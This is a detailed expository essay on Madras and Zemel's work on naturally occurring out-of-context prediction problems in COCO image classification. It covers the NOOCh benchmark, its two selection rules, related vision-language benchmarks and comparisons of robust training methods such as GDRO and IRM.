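# Madras and Zemel on natural out-of-context prediction problems

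## What out-of-context prediction is and how Madras and Zemel define it

Out-of-context prediction is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to predict correctly on inputs that are rare or unusual within its training data. In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so an image classifier trained on them to detect cows can do well by detecting grass. It then gives a low score to a cow standing on pavement. Relying on surroundings can also cause false positives, as when a classifier that associates cars with roads detects a car in an ordinary street scene that has none.

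In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) asked which photographs should count as out of context, and whether the answer changes which methods for repairing such errors look good. David Madras was then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, and Richard Zemel held posts there and at Columbia University. They used existing annotations on COCO, a large public collection of photographs of everyday scenes, to pick out misleading images automatically. From these they built a benchmark, NOOCh (Naturally-Occurring Out-of-context Challenge sets), and compared nine training methods on it. The cow on pavement and the street without cars both come from their images. They call the cow a hard positive because the object is present in unexpected surroundings, and the street a hard negative because the object is absent although the surroundings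 suggest it.

Madras and Zemel had both worked on fairness, where the under-represented cases are people. ML Anthology's *Madras, David* lists four fairness papers from 2018 to 2020, all with Zemel. Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, studied software that flags toxic comments on news sites. In their data, about 28% of comments concerning Black people were labelled toxic, against about 11% of all comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity and flag harmless comments. The mention is a spurious cue, a feature that goes along with the answer in the training data without being what the task is about, as grass is for cows. The 2021 experiments apply this concern to objects in photographs and do not measure how models treat demographic groups.

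### Why ordinary training picks up the grass

The cow example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. A few pictures are weak evidence, but they also measured the effect with automatic wildlife cameras. Their classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at camera locations it had trained on and 41% wrong at new locations in the same region.

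In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen, Zemel and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut. A shortcut works on test data resembling the training data and fails elsewhere. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image. The network classified them by position and ignored shape. Nothing in its training data marked shape as the intended feature.

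The training objective explains part of this. A classifier of this kind outputs a probability that the object is present, and a loss function measures how wrong that output is. The common choice is the negative log-likelihood, or log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, about 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 3.0 when it is 0.05. Empirical risk minimization, or ERM (Madras and Zemel write "expected" instead of "empirical"), is ordinary training, which adjusts the model *f* to minimize the average loss over all *n* training examples.

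L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + R(f)

Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ the log loss, and R an optional penalty that does not depend on the data.

Suppose that 95 of 100 cow photographs show grass (the numbers here are invented). A grass detector gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 on those and 0.05 on the other five, for an average loss of about 0.20. A cruder detector of cow shapes gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 every time, for an average loss of about 0.22. ERM selects the grass detector, although it fails on every cow without grass. Those five photographs form a subgroup, a part of the data that shares some feature, and they are too few to have much weight in the average.

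That arithmetic is only part of the explanation, since a large network can fit all its training images, including the rare ones, and still fail on new images from the rare subgroup. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this with a set of bird pictures in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst subgroup.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when the object is rare. In Madras and Zemel's tasks, between 1% and 10% of photographs contain the object, so a program that always answers "no" would be right at least 90% of the time. They therefore report mainly AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two photographs with cows score 0.9 and 0.4, and two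 without score 0.5 and 0.1, the cow photograph scores higher in three of the four possible pairs and the AUC is 0.75. Because AUC depends only on the ranking, a model can do well on it and still output badly wrong probabilities, which log loss would reveal.

### Rare inputs and inputs from elsewhere

Madras and Zemel define out-of-context (OOC) examples as inputs that are uncommon under the training distribution, the process that generated the training data. Such inputs come from under-represented subgroups, or from regions where the distribution's density is low but not zero. For a cow classifier, a picture of a cow on pavement is an OOC example. "Cow" is still the correct label, and the training set may well have included a few similar pictures. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs usually come from another domain. If the same classifier received a chest X-ray, the best output would be a warning.

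A formula from Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, makes the line sharper. They write the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions:

P_train = Σ q_d P_d

where q_d is the share of domain d. If every test domain had a positive share in training and only the proportions change, they call the problem subpopulation shift. If the test domains had a share of zero, it is domain generalization. The OOC definition belongs with subpopulation shift, and so with the older worry about models that do well on average and badly on a minority. Usage is not settled, though. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, say "subpopulation shift" when the test groups are entirely absent from training.

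### The framework: auxiliary information and a criterion

Surroundings can mean background, neighbouring objects, lighting or the camera, so "unusual surroundings" does not yet pick out any particular photographs. Madras and Zemel observe that benchmark designers settle the matter in three steps, often without spelling them out:

1. Find auxiliary information C, some extra annotation on the data such as a background label, a date or a caption.
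2. Choose an OOC criterion φ, a yes-or-no function of C that equals 1 for the examples that count as out of context.
3. Restrict the test set to examples with φ = 1. Optionally, restrict the training set to examples with φ = 0.

They fit five existing benchmarks into this scheme.

| Benchmark | Task | Auxiliary information C | φ = 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Background and bird do not match |
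| iWildCam | Animal species | Camera that took the photograph | Camera is not a training camera |
| FMoW | Land use in satellite images | Date of the image | Date is 2013 or later |
| ImageNet-A | Object in a photograph | Highest log loss among a set of classifiers | Loss is at least −log 0.15 |
| Breeds | Broad class, such as "dog" | Subclass, such as breed | Subclass is in the test group |

Waterbirds is the easiest to follow. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, which leaves just 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 images. These are rare and possible, as the definition requires. (Strictly, φ here depends on the bird's label as well as on C.)

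The other four fit the definition less well. In iWildCam, the test photographs come from 48 cameras not used in training. The training photographs come from 243 cameras according to Koh and colleagues, and 245 according to Madras and Zemel's table. FMoW trains on satellite images from before 2013 and tests on images from 2016 onwards, with the years between kept for validation. A model in Breeds may have to recognize Dalmatians as dogs after training only on poodles and terriers. In each case the designers followed the optional half of step 3, which leaves only examples with φ = 0 in the training set. Examples with φ = 1 then have zero density under the training distribution, so by the paper's own definition they are no longer OOC.

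A partial defence is that Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to training and test at random, so a new camera is drawn from the same population of cameras, even though its photographs are new to the model. Whether it lies inside the training distribution depends on which population one means. This defence does not apply to FMoW, where the test images all come from later years.

ImageNet-A fits the definition worst. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered new images from the web and discarded an image if either of two existing classifiers gave the correct class more than 15% probability. Both classifiers therefore had to do badly, whereas the table's condition on the *highest* loss needs only one to fail. Much of the selection was also manual. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed the classifier filter, a limit on repeated confusions cut these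 to 1,452, and people chose 80. Madras and Zemel note that their formula leaves out several filtering steps.

The scheme also covers later work such as *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used COCO's object labels as C and scored how often two kinds of object share a photograph, compared with chance. Toasters and microwaves score high, while toasters and cars score low. Its φ selects photographs in which an object appears with partners from the bottom fifth of that object's scores and none from the top fifth. Recent vision models did 5 to 11 percentage points worse on these than on photographs with typical partners. A larger detector had a smaller gap than a smaller one (5.4 points against 9.5), but a model trained on about five times as many image–text pairs as its predecessor had a larger gap (11.0 against 9.5).

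These photographs could be harder for reasons unrelated to context, such as clutter, so the same authors also tested people on computer-generated scenes. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it stood alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it stood among objects that never accompany it in COCO. A fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

### What the framework leaves undecided

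Designers who write down C and φ have to specify which kind of robustness their benchmark tests, which is often unclear when they only use the word "robustness". This makes it clear that Waterbirds tests models on mismatched backgrounds and iWildCam tests them on images from unfamiliar cameras, and that a model that does well on one may not do well on the other.

This definition is so general that almost any subset of the data fits it. If C takes k values, there are 2ᵏ possible criteria, which for iWildCam's 323 cameras comes to about 10⁹⁷. If C identifies every photograph individually, any subset is the φ = 1 set of some criterion, including the photographs taken on Tuesdays. None of the three steps requires the chosen examples to be rare or their surroundings to be misleading. In ImageNet-A, for example, φ selects images because classifiers fail on them, and the failures that Hendrycks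 and colleagues describe include confusions of texture and shape as well as misleading backgrounds.

Evidence from outside the framework can rule out some bad choices. A designer can count how often the selected cases occur in training, or check that people still find them easy. Santurkar and colleagues tested people on Breeds and found that human accuracy dropped only slightly on the new subclasses, while standard models lost more than 30% in most cases. That result shows the task is fair, but it does not settle which kind of context a benchmark should test. An ecologist about to install new cameras and a company whose satellite images grow older each year need different criteria, and neither is correct in general. Madras and Zemel accept this, holding that any measurement of OOC performance selects a particular notion of it. Their own two rules, one based on accompanying objects and the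 other on captions, are different choices of φ over the same photographs.

They concede a further limit that applies to any choice of φ. Annotations record only what somebody thought to annotate, while OOC examples are exceptions to rules, and some of them "can only be discovered through qualitative examination". They write that expert inspection of odd cases may always remain the gold standard, but argue for automatic selection because models and datasets have grown too large to rely on inspection alone.

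## Two rules for finding out-of-context photographs

COCO's annotators wrote five captions for each photograph and outlined and named each "thing" in it, meaning an object with a definite size and shape, such as a cow or a car. They did not label grass, road or sky, which are often the most important context cues. COCO-Stuff, a later set of annotations for the same images, adds outlines for this kind of "stuff", which has no definite extent. Together the annotations give 171 tasks, 81 for things and 90 for stuff, in which a model decides whether an image contains a given kind of thing or stuff. Because COCO's test labels are not public, Madras and Zemel pooled the public training and validation images and split them again into 86,302 for training, 12,328 for validation and 24,657 for testing.

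### Context as large companion objects

The co-occurrence/extractibility (CE) rule starts from two properties of a useful cue C for an object Y. The cue often appears alongside Y, and it is easier to detect than Y (more "extractible"). If it were harder to detect, a model could simply look for Y directly. Madras and Zemel use size as a stand-in for ease of detection. Area(C) is the total share of the image that objects of kind C cover, and it is 0 when there are none. Over the training photographs that contain Y, they compute

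A(C,Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y = 1]

where E means the average. A high value means that photographs of Y usually contain C and that C takes up more of the picture. C counts as a context cue for Y when A(C,Y) exceeds a threshold α, which they set at 0.05. Many of the resulting cues are intuitive: road for cars, dining table for bowls, grass for cows. About 70 of the 171 objects have at least one cue and some have several. Surfboards, for example, have sea and sky.

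A second threshold, β, sets how much of a photograph a cue must cover to matter. A hard positive contains Y, and every cue for Y covers less than β of the image. (An object with no cues has no hard positives.) A hard negative lacks Y, but at least one cue covers more than β. The rules differ because Madras and Zemel make what they call a noisy-or assumption, that any single cue is evidence for Y and only the absence of all cues is evidence against it. A photograph of a surfboard is therefore a hard positive only if sea and sky are both nearly absent, while a large sky is enough to make a photograph without a surfboard a hard negative.

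Here is an invented example with three training photographs of cows.

| Training photograph (invented) | Area of cow | Area of grass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a large meadow | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cow by a fence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cow on a road | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The average difference is 0.35 / 3, or about 0.117. This is above 0.05, so grass is a cue for cows. If grass is the only cue and β is 0.1, a test photograph of a cow with grass covering 0.02 of the image is a hard positive, and one of an empty meadow with grass covering 0.60 is a hard negative. A photograph of a cow with grass covering 0.40 of the image is neither, and Madras and Zemel call such examples easy.

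The main text of their paper gives β = 1, while the appendix and a figure caption give 0.1. If area is a share of the image, β cannot be 1, because no share exceeds 1. With that value there would be no hard negatives, and nearly every photograph of a cow would be a hard positive, but the paper lists 2,360 hard negatives for cows in the test set.

This rule handles close-ups poorly. A cow that fills 95% of the picture leaves at most 5% for grass, so the photograph counts as a hard positive even if the cow is standing in a meadow and is very easy to detect.

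### Context as the gist of a scene

The gist criterion uses a broader idea of context, the overall content of a scene, which people recognize easily. Madras and Zemel assume that captions capture it. They ran each caption through SBERT, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Averaging the embeddings of a photograph's five captions gives one embedding e(x) for the photograph. Averaging these over all training photographs that contain Y gives μ, a kind of typical caption for Y. The rule compares the two by cosine similarity:

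s(x) = e(x) · μ / (‖e(x)‖ ‖μ‖)

This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common. A photograph with Y is a hard positive if s(x) is below a threshold τ, and a photograph without Y is a hard negative if s(x) is above τ. The calculation of μ excludes photographs without Y, on the assumption that their captions have little in common with each other.

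Madras and Zemel set τ separately for each task so that the gist rule finds as many hard positives and hard negatives as the CE rule. They describe a single threshold in the main text, but matching both counts generally takes two, and the appendix lists two for each task. Both are 0.48 for cars, but for airplanes they are 0.81 for positives and 0.19 for negatives. A photograph with a similarity of 0.5 is therefore out of context whether or not it contains an airplane. If it does, its captions are too unlike the typical ones, and if it doesn't, they are too similar. Equal counts make the two rules easier to compare, but on a task like this "unusual gist" means something different for positives and negatives.

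A photograph of the inside of an airplane is a hard positive under the CE rule because no sky is visible. The two rules can disagree about the same photograph. Cows standing on pavement are a hard positive under the CE rule because there is no grass, but not under the gist rule, because the cows are the main subject. A photograph of a giraffe with several white cows in a grassy field behind it is a hard positive only under the gist rule, because there is plenty of grass and the giraffe is the main subject.

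These examples also suggest that the rules depend on more than an object's surroundings. A caption for the cows on pavement will almost certainly include the word "cow", which alone probably brings the embedding closer to the typical cow caption, but a caption for the giraffe may leave out the cows. The gist rule therefore partly measures how prominent the object is, and small or distant objects are harder to detect in any surroundings. In the airplane interior, the airplane's usual outline is missing along with the sky, so a classifier could fail because of the unfamiliar view.

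### Choosing the twelve tasks

To check that the rules find difficult photographs, Madras and Zemel trained an ordinary (ERM) classifier for each of the 171 objects. Under both rules, hard positives had a higher average loss than positives in general on nearly all tasks, and hard negatives had a higher average loss than negatives in general. This is some evidence that the rules find harder photographs, but it does not show that context makes them hard.

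Madras and Zemel then ranked the tasks by the gap between the average loss on CE-hard examples and the average loss on all examples. They required at least 50 hard positives and 50 hard negatives per task, and they dropped sheep, handbag, bottle and wine glass as too similar to cow, backpack and cup. The top 12 tasks form NOOCh: car, bowl, boat, fire hydrant, airplane, cow, backpack, cup, surfboard, tie, sports ball and kite. Each rule gives one set of hard examples per task, for 24 challenge sets in total. The number of hard examples varies a lot between tasks. In the table below, percentages are shares of all test photographs with the object (for hard positives) or without it (for hard negatives).

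| Task | Test photographs with the object | Hard positives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 1,463 | 944 (65%) | 1,084 (5%) |
| Car | 2,585 | 1,539 (60%) | 949 (4%) |
| Cow | 445 | 194 (44%) | 2,360 (10%) |
| Airplane | 635 | 258 (41%) | 3,622 (15%) |
| Kite | 451 | 55 (12%) | 6,725 (28%) |

In five of the 12 tasks, hard positives make up more than half of all positives, which fits poorly with a definition of out-of-context examples as uncommon ones. For example, most test photographs of cars show little or no road. These photographs make up only about 6% of the whole test set, but only because photographs of cars are a small part of it too.

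The ranking also changes the mix of positives and negatives. For cars, positives make up 62% of the hard examples but only about 10% of the test set, and ordinary classifiers do worse on positives because they are the rarer class. Madras and Zemel appear to have averaged the loss over hard positives and hard negatives together, in which case part of the gap for cars comes from this mix rather than from context.

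Madras and Zemel chose tasks on which ordinary training (ERM) fails, then used them to compare ERM with its alternatives. This puts ERM at a disadvantage and gives methods that target reliance on context the most room to improve on it. It is reasonable to study the tasks where context does the most damage, but the scores do not carry over to a typical COCO object. The selection used only the CE rule, so the gist sets cover the same 12 tasks, whether or not the gist rule would have ranked them highest. The problem is limited because the ERM classifiers in the later comparison had a different optimizer and learning rate from those used in the selection, so the ranking did not simply pick out the chance errors of the classifiers being compared.

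The formula for A(C,Y) has another weakness, which Madras and Zemel do not raise when they present the rule. An informative cue has to be more common in photographs with the object than in those without it, but A is an average over only the photographs that contain Y. Suppose that walls cover 40% of every photograph, with or without a cup, and that cups cover 2% on average (again invented numbers). Then A is 0.38, far above the threshold, even though the presence of a wall gives no information about whether there is a cup.

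Madras and Zemel list playing fields and people as the cues for tennis rackets. Under the CE rule, any photograph without a racket in which people cover more than a tenth of the image is a hard negative, even if it shows a family dinner. Tennis rackets are not among the 12 tasks, but the airplane task may have a similar problem with sky. Of the photographs without an airplane, 15% count as hard negatives, and many may just be outdoor scenes. Madras and Zemel note that hard negatives are easier for ERM than hard positives, which they attribute to negatives being the majority class. Uninformative cues could be another reason.

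The comparison with chance that Gairola and colleagues used in *Stranger Things* would correct this, since it gives no credit to a companion that is common everywhere. There is also some evidence that the missing quantity affects models' answers. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) tested two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They showed the models single objects on a grey background and asked them to choose the kind of scene from eight options. Correct answers were predicted both by how often the object appears in scenes of the correct kind, which A(C,Y) roughly captures, and by how exclusively it appears there, which A(C,Y) leaves out. Exclusivity was the stronger predictor, with standardized coefficients of 0.78 against 0.54 for one model and 0.70 against 0.45 for the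 other. This is only indirect evidence about inferring one object from another, because the task was to infer a scene from an object.

### The same two cases in vision-language models

Each NOOCh classifier detects one kind of object, whereas a vision-language model can answer questions about any object. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested such models on the equivalents of hard positives and hard negatives, but did not cite Madras and Zemel. In *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) choose hard negatives partly by co-occurrence in COCO, much as the CE rule does, but they use "hard positive" differently, for objects that are small, partly hidden or otherwise hard to make out.

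Li and colleagues also began with COCO photographs. For the "yes" questions, they divided the objects in each photograph at the median area and treated the larger ones as context. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and asked whether a particular smaller object was present. If GPT-5 answered "no", the smaller object became a candidate for a question. For the "no" questions, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to find the most similar other photograph in the collection. They then used CLIP to rank absent objects by how well their names matched that similar photograph. For a kitchen, the top-ranked objects might be an oven and a microwave.

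Li and colleagues first ran a small paired test with 50 questions from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is present. They kept each photograph and correct answer but changed the object in the question. On a baseball field, a question about a bat became one about a vehicle in the scene. For a rural scene with a cow, a question about an absent truck became one about an absent sheep. GPT-5's F1 score fell from 100 to about 61, and three other models fell from between 96 and 98 to about 58. (F1 combines precision and recall, here averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, and guessing gives about 50.) They conclude that low-level visual difficulty cannot explain the drop, because the photographs are identical. That goes too far, since a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be harder to see than the bat. The test is also small, with 25 questions for each answer.

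The drop was much smaller on the full benchmark of 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs. GPT-5 scored 78.6, down from 88.6 on POPE, and Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, scored 79.6, down from 88.0. Most of GPT-5's errors were missed objects. It failed to report 29% of the objects that were present and wrongly reported 11% of those that were absent.

Object size explains some of this. Small objects make up 45% of ORIC's objects and 28% of POPE's, because ORIC's questions only cover the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. But GPT-5 also did worse on ORIC within each size class. It reported 68% of the small objects that were present, down from 78% on POPE, 72% of medium ones, down from 88%, and 84% of large ones, down from 94%. Both of ORIC's selection methods also made the questions harder than choosing objects at random, although random choice would bring in more large objects. GPT-5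 found 82% of the present objects chosen at random and 72% of those selected as unexpected. For absent objects, it answered 96% of questions correctly with random choice and 84% with ORIC's selection.

ORIC has a selection effect similar to NOOCh's. Every "yes" question is about an object that GPT-5 predicted would be absent when given only the names of the larger objects. The benchmark may therefore be harder for GPT-5 than for models that make different predictions, much as the choice of tasks in NOOCh puts ERM at a disadvantage.

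Li and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and reported a 2% error rate. Some of the six errors were wrong labels in COCO. However, they rated the conflict between object and scene as strong in only 169 questions and as borderline in 125, so roughly four in ten questions are weak examples of what the benchmark is meant to test.

They also sorted 50 of GPT-5's persistent errors by the kind of context involved. The context was the overall scene in 25 errors and particular companion objects in 14. In the other 11, the visible objects nearly formed a set and the question was about the missing member. This sorting roughly separates gist errors from CE errors. About half of the questions in the hand-checked sample were also scene questions, so the counts are not evidence that scenes mislead GPT-5 more than companion objects do.

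Training partly corrects this weakness. After reinforcement learning on 600 further questions of this type, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. Most of the gain came from questions about absent objects, where accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, compared with a rise from 75% to 76% for present objects.

The models in ORIC date from 2025 or earlier, and tests of newer ones measure slightly different things. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on 124 computer-generated scenes, each with one unexpected object present and one expected object removed. The benchmark pressures the model through the prompt, which may state that the user is certain the object is absent, so its robustness score measures deference to a user more than reliance on surroundings. *CDH-Bench* (2026) uses images that contradict common sense, but asks about attributes,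 counts and relations rather than whether an object is present. Its results show that reliance on expectation still varied widely between leading models in early 2026. GPT-5.4 answered 63.7% of yes-or-no questions correctly on these images and 93.3% on ordinary counterparts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.3% and 87.7% correctly.

Natural photographs make it hard to separate the effect of an object's surroundings from that of its visibility. To control for this, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of labelled images and pasted them onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They ranked the backgrounds by how closely the removed object was related to the pasted one, using similarities inside ten image classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most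 related. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and backgrounds. On a minority of backgrounds, more often those showing human environments, accuracy rose as the objects became less related.

The shape of the curve also depended on how Bersch and colleagues measured relatedness. Distances from several kinds of image classifier all gave a steady decline, but distances based on language or on a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts gave different curves. This matters for the gist rule, which uses only the language of a photograph's captions to measure how unusual the photograph is.

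## How nine training methods performed on the hard photographs

Madras and Zemel trained classifiers for the twelve NOOCh tasks with nine methods. One is ERM, or ordinary training. The other eight aim to do better on the photographs that ERM tends to get wrong, and they differ mainly in how they identify those photographs. Some use the frequency of each label, some use an annotation of the surroundings, and some use the model's own errors during training.

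### What each method minimizes

Label reweighting multiplies each photograph's loss by (1/w)^α, where w is the share of training photographs with the same label. With α = 0 this is ERM, and with α = 1 the two labels have equal total weight. Cows appear in about 2% of photographs, so α = 1 gives a photograph with a cow about 50 times the weight of one without, and α = 0.5 gives it about 7 times the weight. Label undersampling draws photographs with probability proportional to these weights, so the common label appears less often in training. Both methods use only the label, so they treat a cow on pavement the same as a cow in a meadow.

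The environment methods do. An environment is a labelled group of training photographs, and the cow task has four: cow with grass, cow without grass, grass without a cow, and neither. Environment reweighting and environment undersampling work like the label versions, except that w is the share of the photograph's environment. Group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO) minimizes the loss of the worst environment:

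L(f) = max_c { ℓ_c(f) + K/√n_c } + R(f)

Here ℓ_c is the average loss in environment c, n_c is the number of photographs in it, K is a setting, and R is the same optional penalty as in ERM. Because the term K/√n_c does not depend on the model, it affects only which environment counts as the worst, and it makes small environments more likely to do so. With K = 240, the largest value in the experiments, the term adds 4.8 to the loss of an environment with 2,500 photographs and 0.96 to the loss of one with 62,500. The larger environment then counts as the worst only if its own loss is at least 3.84 higher than the smaller one's.

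Invariant risk minimization (IRM) sums the average loss in each environment, plus a penalty for each. An environment's penalty is large when slightly scaling the model's outputs up or down would change its loss a lot. The aim is a model whose final step is optimal in every environment at once, which should favour features that relate to the label in the same way everywhere.

The two adaptive methods use no annotation of the surroundings. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the loss over only the worst-scoring share of photographs, here 5%, 10% or 15%. Focal loss keeps all the photographs but shrinks the loss on those the model already gets right:

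L(f) = (1/n) Σ −(1 − qᵢ)^γ log qᵢ + R(f)

where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary log loss. With γ = 1, a photograph with q = 0.95 has its loss cut from 0.051 to 0.003, while one with q = 0.05 hardly changes, from 3.00 to 2.85.

### How the comparison worked

For every classifier, Madras and Zemel took a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and trained it further on each task. They ran each setting with three random seeds and stopped training once the validation loss had not improved for three passes through the data. ERM has no setting of its own to tune, and they tried three values for CVaR and four for each of the other methods. They chose among these values using only the hard validation photographs, keeping the value for which the higher of the losses on positives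 and negatives was lowest.

Each environment combines the label with the object's strongest context cue, which is the same kind of information the CE rule uses. GDRO therefore trains directly on groups such as "cow without grass" that largely coincide with the CE-hard photographs. It has no comparable information about the captions that the gist rule uses.

Choosing settings on hard validation photographs also gives methods information about the benchmark, even if they use no environments. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on four image and text datasets. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst test group fell by an average of 14.9 points for GDRO and 15.6 for ERM. ERM therefore benefits from such tuning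 too, but it had no setting to tune in the NOOCh experiments. According to a large study described in *Contextures* (2025), reweighting was no better than ERM on most real datasets, and earlier gains were due to poorly tuned ERM. Poor tuning could also explain part of ERM's deficit on NOOCh, although Madras and Zemel saw little or no improvement when they tried learning-rate schedules and image augmentation for ERM.

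Some choices of settings also rest on very few photographs. The validation set is half the size of the test set, so it probably has fewer than 30 hard positives for kites. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared GDRO and four other correction methods under deliberately scarce data and found that the choice of settings was unreliable when the validation set had too few minority examples.

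### Scores on the hard photographs

The table gives averages over the twelve tasks. The three error columns are for NOOCh-CE.

| Method | AUC, CE-hard | AUC, gist-hard | Error, hard positives | Error, hard negatives | Error, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.495 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Label reweighting | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.033 |
| Label undersampling | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.410 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
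| Environment reweighting | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.320 | 0.068 | 0.044 |
| Environment undersampling | 0.888 | 0.847 | 0.410 | 0.044 | 0.017 |
| GDRO | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.201 | 0.136 | 0.104 |
| IRM | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.243 | 0.154 | 0.079 |
| CVaR | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.518 | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| Focal loss | 0.857 | 0.815 | 0.200 | 0.285 | 0.049 |

The four environment methods have the highest AUC under both rules. Madras and Zemel conclude that access to auxiliary information matters more than the algorithm, and the reweighting results are their best evidence. On the CE sets, reweighting by environment instead of by label raised AUC by 0.035 with the same algorithm. Switching from environment reweighting to GDRO, which uses the same information, added only 0.006. On the gist sets, these two changes added 0.019 and zero.

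Undersampling fits the claim less well. Using environments raised its CE score by 0.019, but GDRO scored another 0.023 higher with the same environments. The settings may partly explain this, because the experiments covered values of α up to 2 for environment reweighting but only up to 1 for environment undersampling.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. GDRO and environment reweighting were within 0.013 of each other on nine of the twelve CE tasks, but GDRO was ahead by 0.058 on backpacks and 0.050 on ties, and behind by 0.054 on cups, where it also did worse than ERM (0.825 against 0.870). About two-thirds of environment reweighting's total gain over ERM came from cars, bowls and boats.

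The claim has mixed support on other datasets. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that discarding training data until all groups were the same size gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8% across their four datasets, compared with 80.5% for GDRO. GDRO's whole lead came from one dataset of sentence pairs. But *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the weights of training examples and outperforms GDRO with fewer group labels, so a better algorithm can make up for some missing information.

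All nine methods scored lower on the gist sets, and GDRO's lead over ERM halved, from 0.046 to 0.023. CVaR, which uses no information about surroundings, beat ERM on these sets by about half as much as GDRO did.

### What the gains cost

Going from ERM to GDRO on NOOCh-CE cut the error on hard positives from 0.495 to 0.201, but raised it from 0.032 to 0.136 on hard negatives and from 0.012 to 0.104 on easy photographs. The gist sets show the same pattern, with the error on easy photographs rising from 0.010 to 0.064. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and similarly found that gains in accuracy on the worst group worsened other important measures.

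A classifier answers "yes" only when its output passes a cut-off, normally a probability of 0.5, so its error rates depend on the general level of its outputs as well as on how well it tells photographs apart. If all outputs rise, the model misses fewer objects and raises more false alarms, even if it is no better at telling photographs apart. AUC does not depend on the cut-off, so it helps to separate the two effects. Focal loss had almost the same error on hard positives as GDRO, 0.200, but its AUC of 0.857 was below ERM's. Its lower error on hard positives therefore came from a shift towards "yes", and lowering ERM's cut-off would probably have had much the same effect. It is unclear why the shift went in that direction, since the focal-loss formula treats positives and negatives alike. GDRO did improve the ranking of hard photographs. For the same share of missed hard positives, it raised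 fewer than half as many false alarms on hard negatives as focal loss.

GDRO ranked the easy photographs less accurately than ERM did, with an AUC of 0.952 against 0.984, so a different cut-off would not remove its whole disadvantage on them.

The car task is the extreme case, where GDRO got 46.5% of the easy photographs wrong. Only about 1,050 of the 22,169 easy photographs contain a car, so it must have wrongly predicted a car in at least 43% of those without one. It made the same mistake on only 17.6% of the hard negatives, which show a road but no car. Its classifiers therefore wrongly predicted cars more often in scenes with little or no road than in scenes with an empty road, which suggests that they had learned to treat a road as evidence against a car.

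AUC on the CE-hard photographs does not penalize this. Under the CE rule, every hard negative shows more of some cue than any hard positive does, so a program that ignored the object and ranked photographs by how little of the cues they showed would have a perfect AUC of 1. Some of GDRO's gain on the CE sets may come from such overcorrection. The choice of settings also ignored easy photographs, so it could not prevent this either. The result for cars varied widely between seeds. The GDRO models chosen for the gist version of the task had a much lower easy error of 13.1%.

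Switching from ERM to GDRO helped on some photographs and hurt on others. The largest improvement on a hard positive for cars was on a photograph of a living room with a tiny toy car on a shelf. ERM gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.1%, and GDRO gave it 87%. For the cows on pavement, the probability rose from about 0.6% to 50%. For the white cows in a field behind a giraffe, where the grass is a helpful cue, it fell from 74% to 25%.

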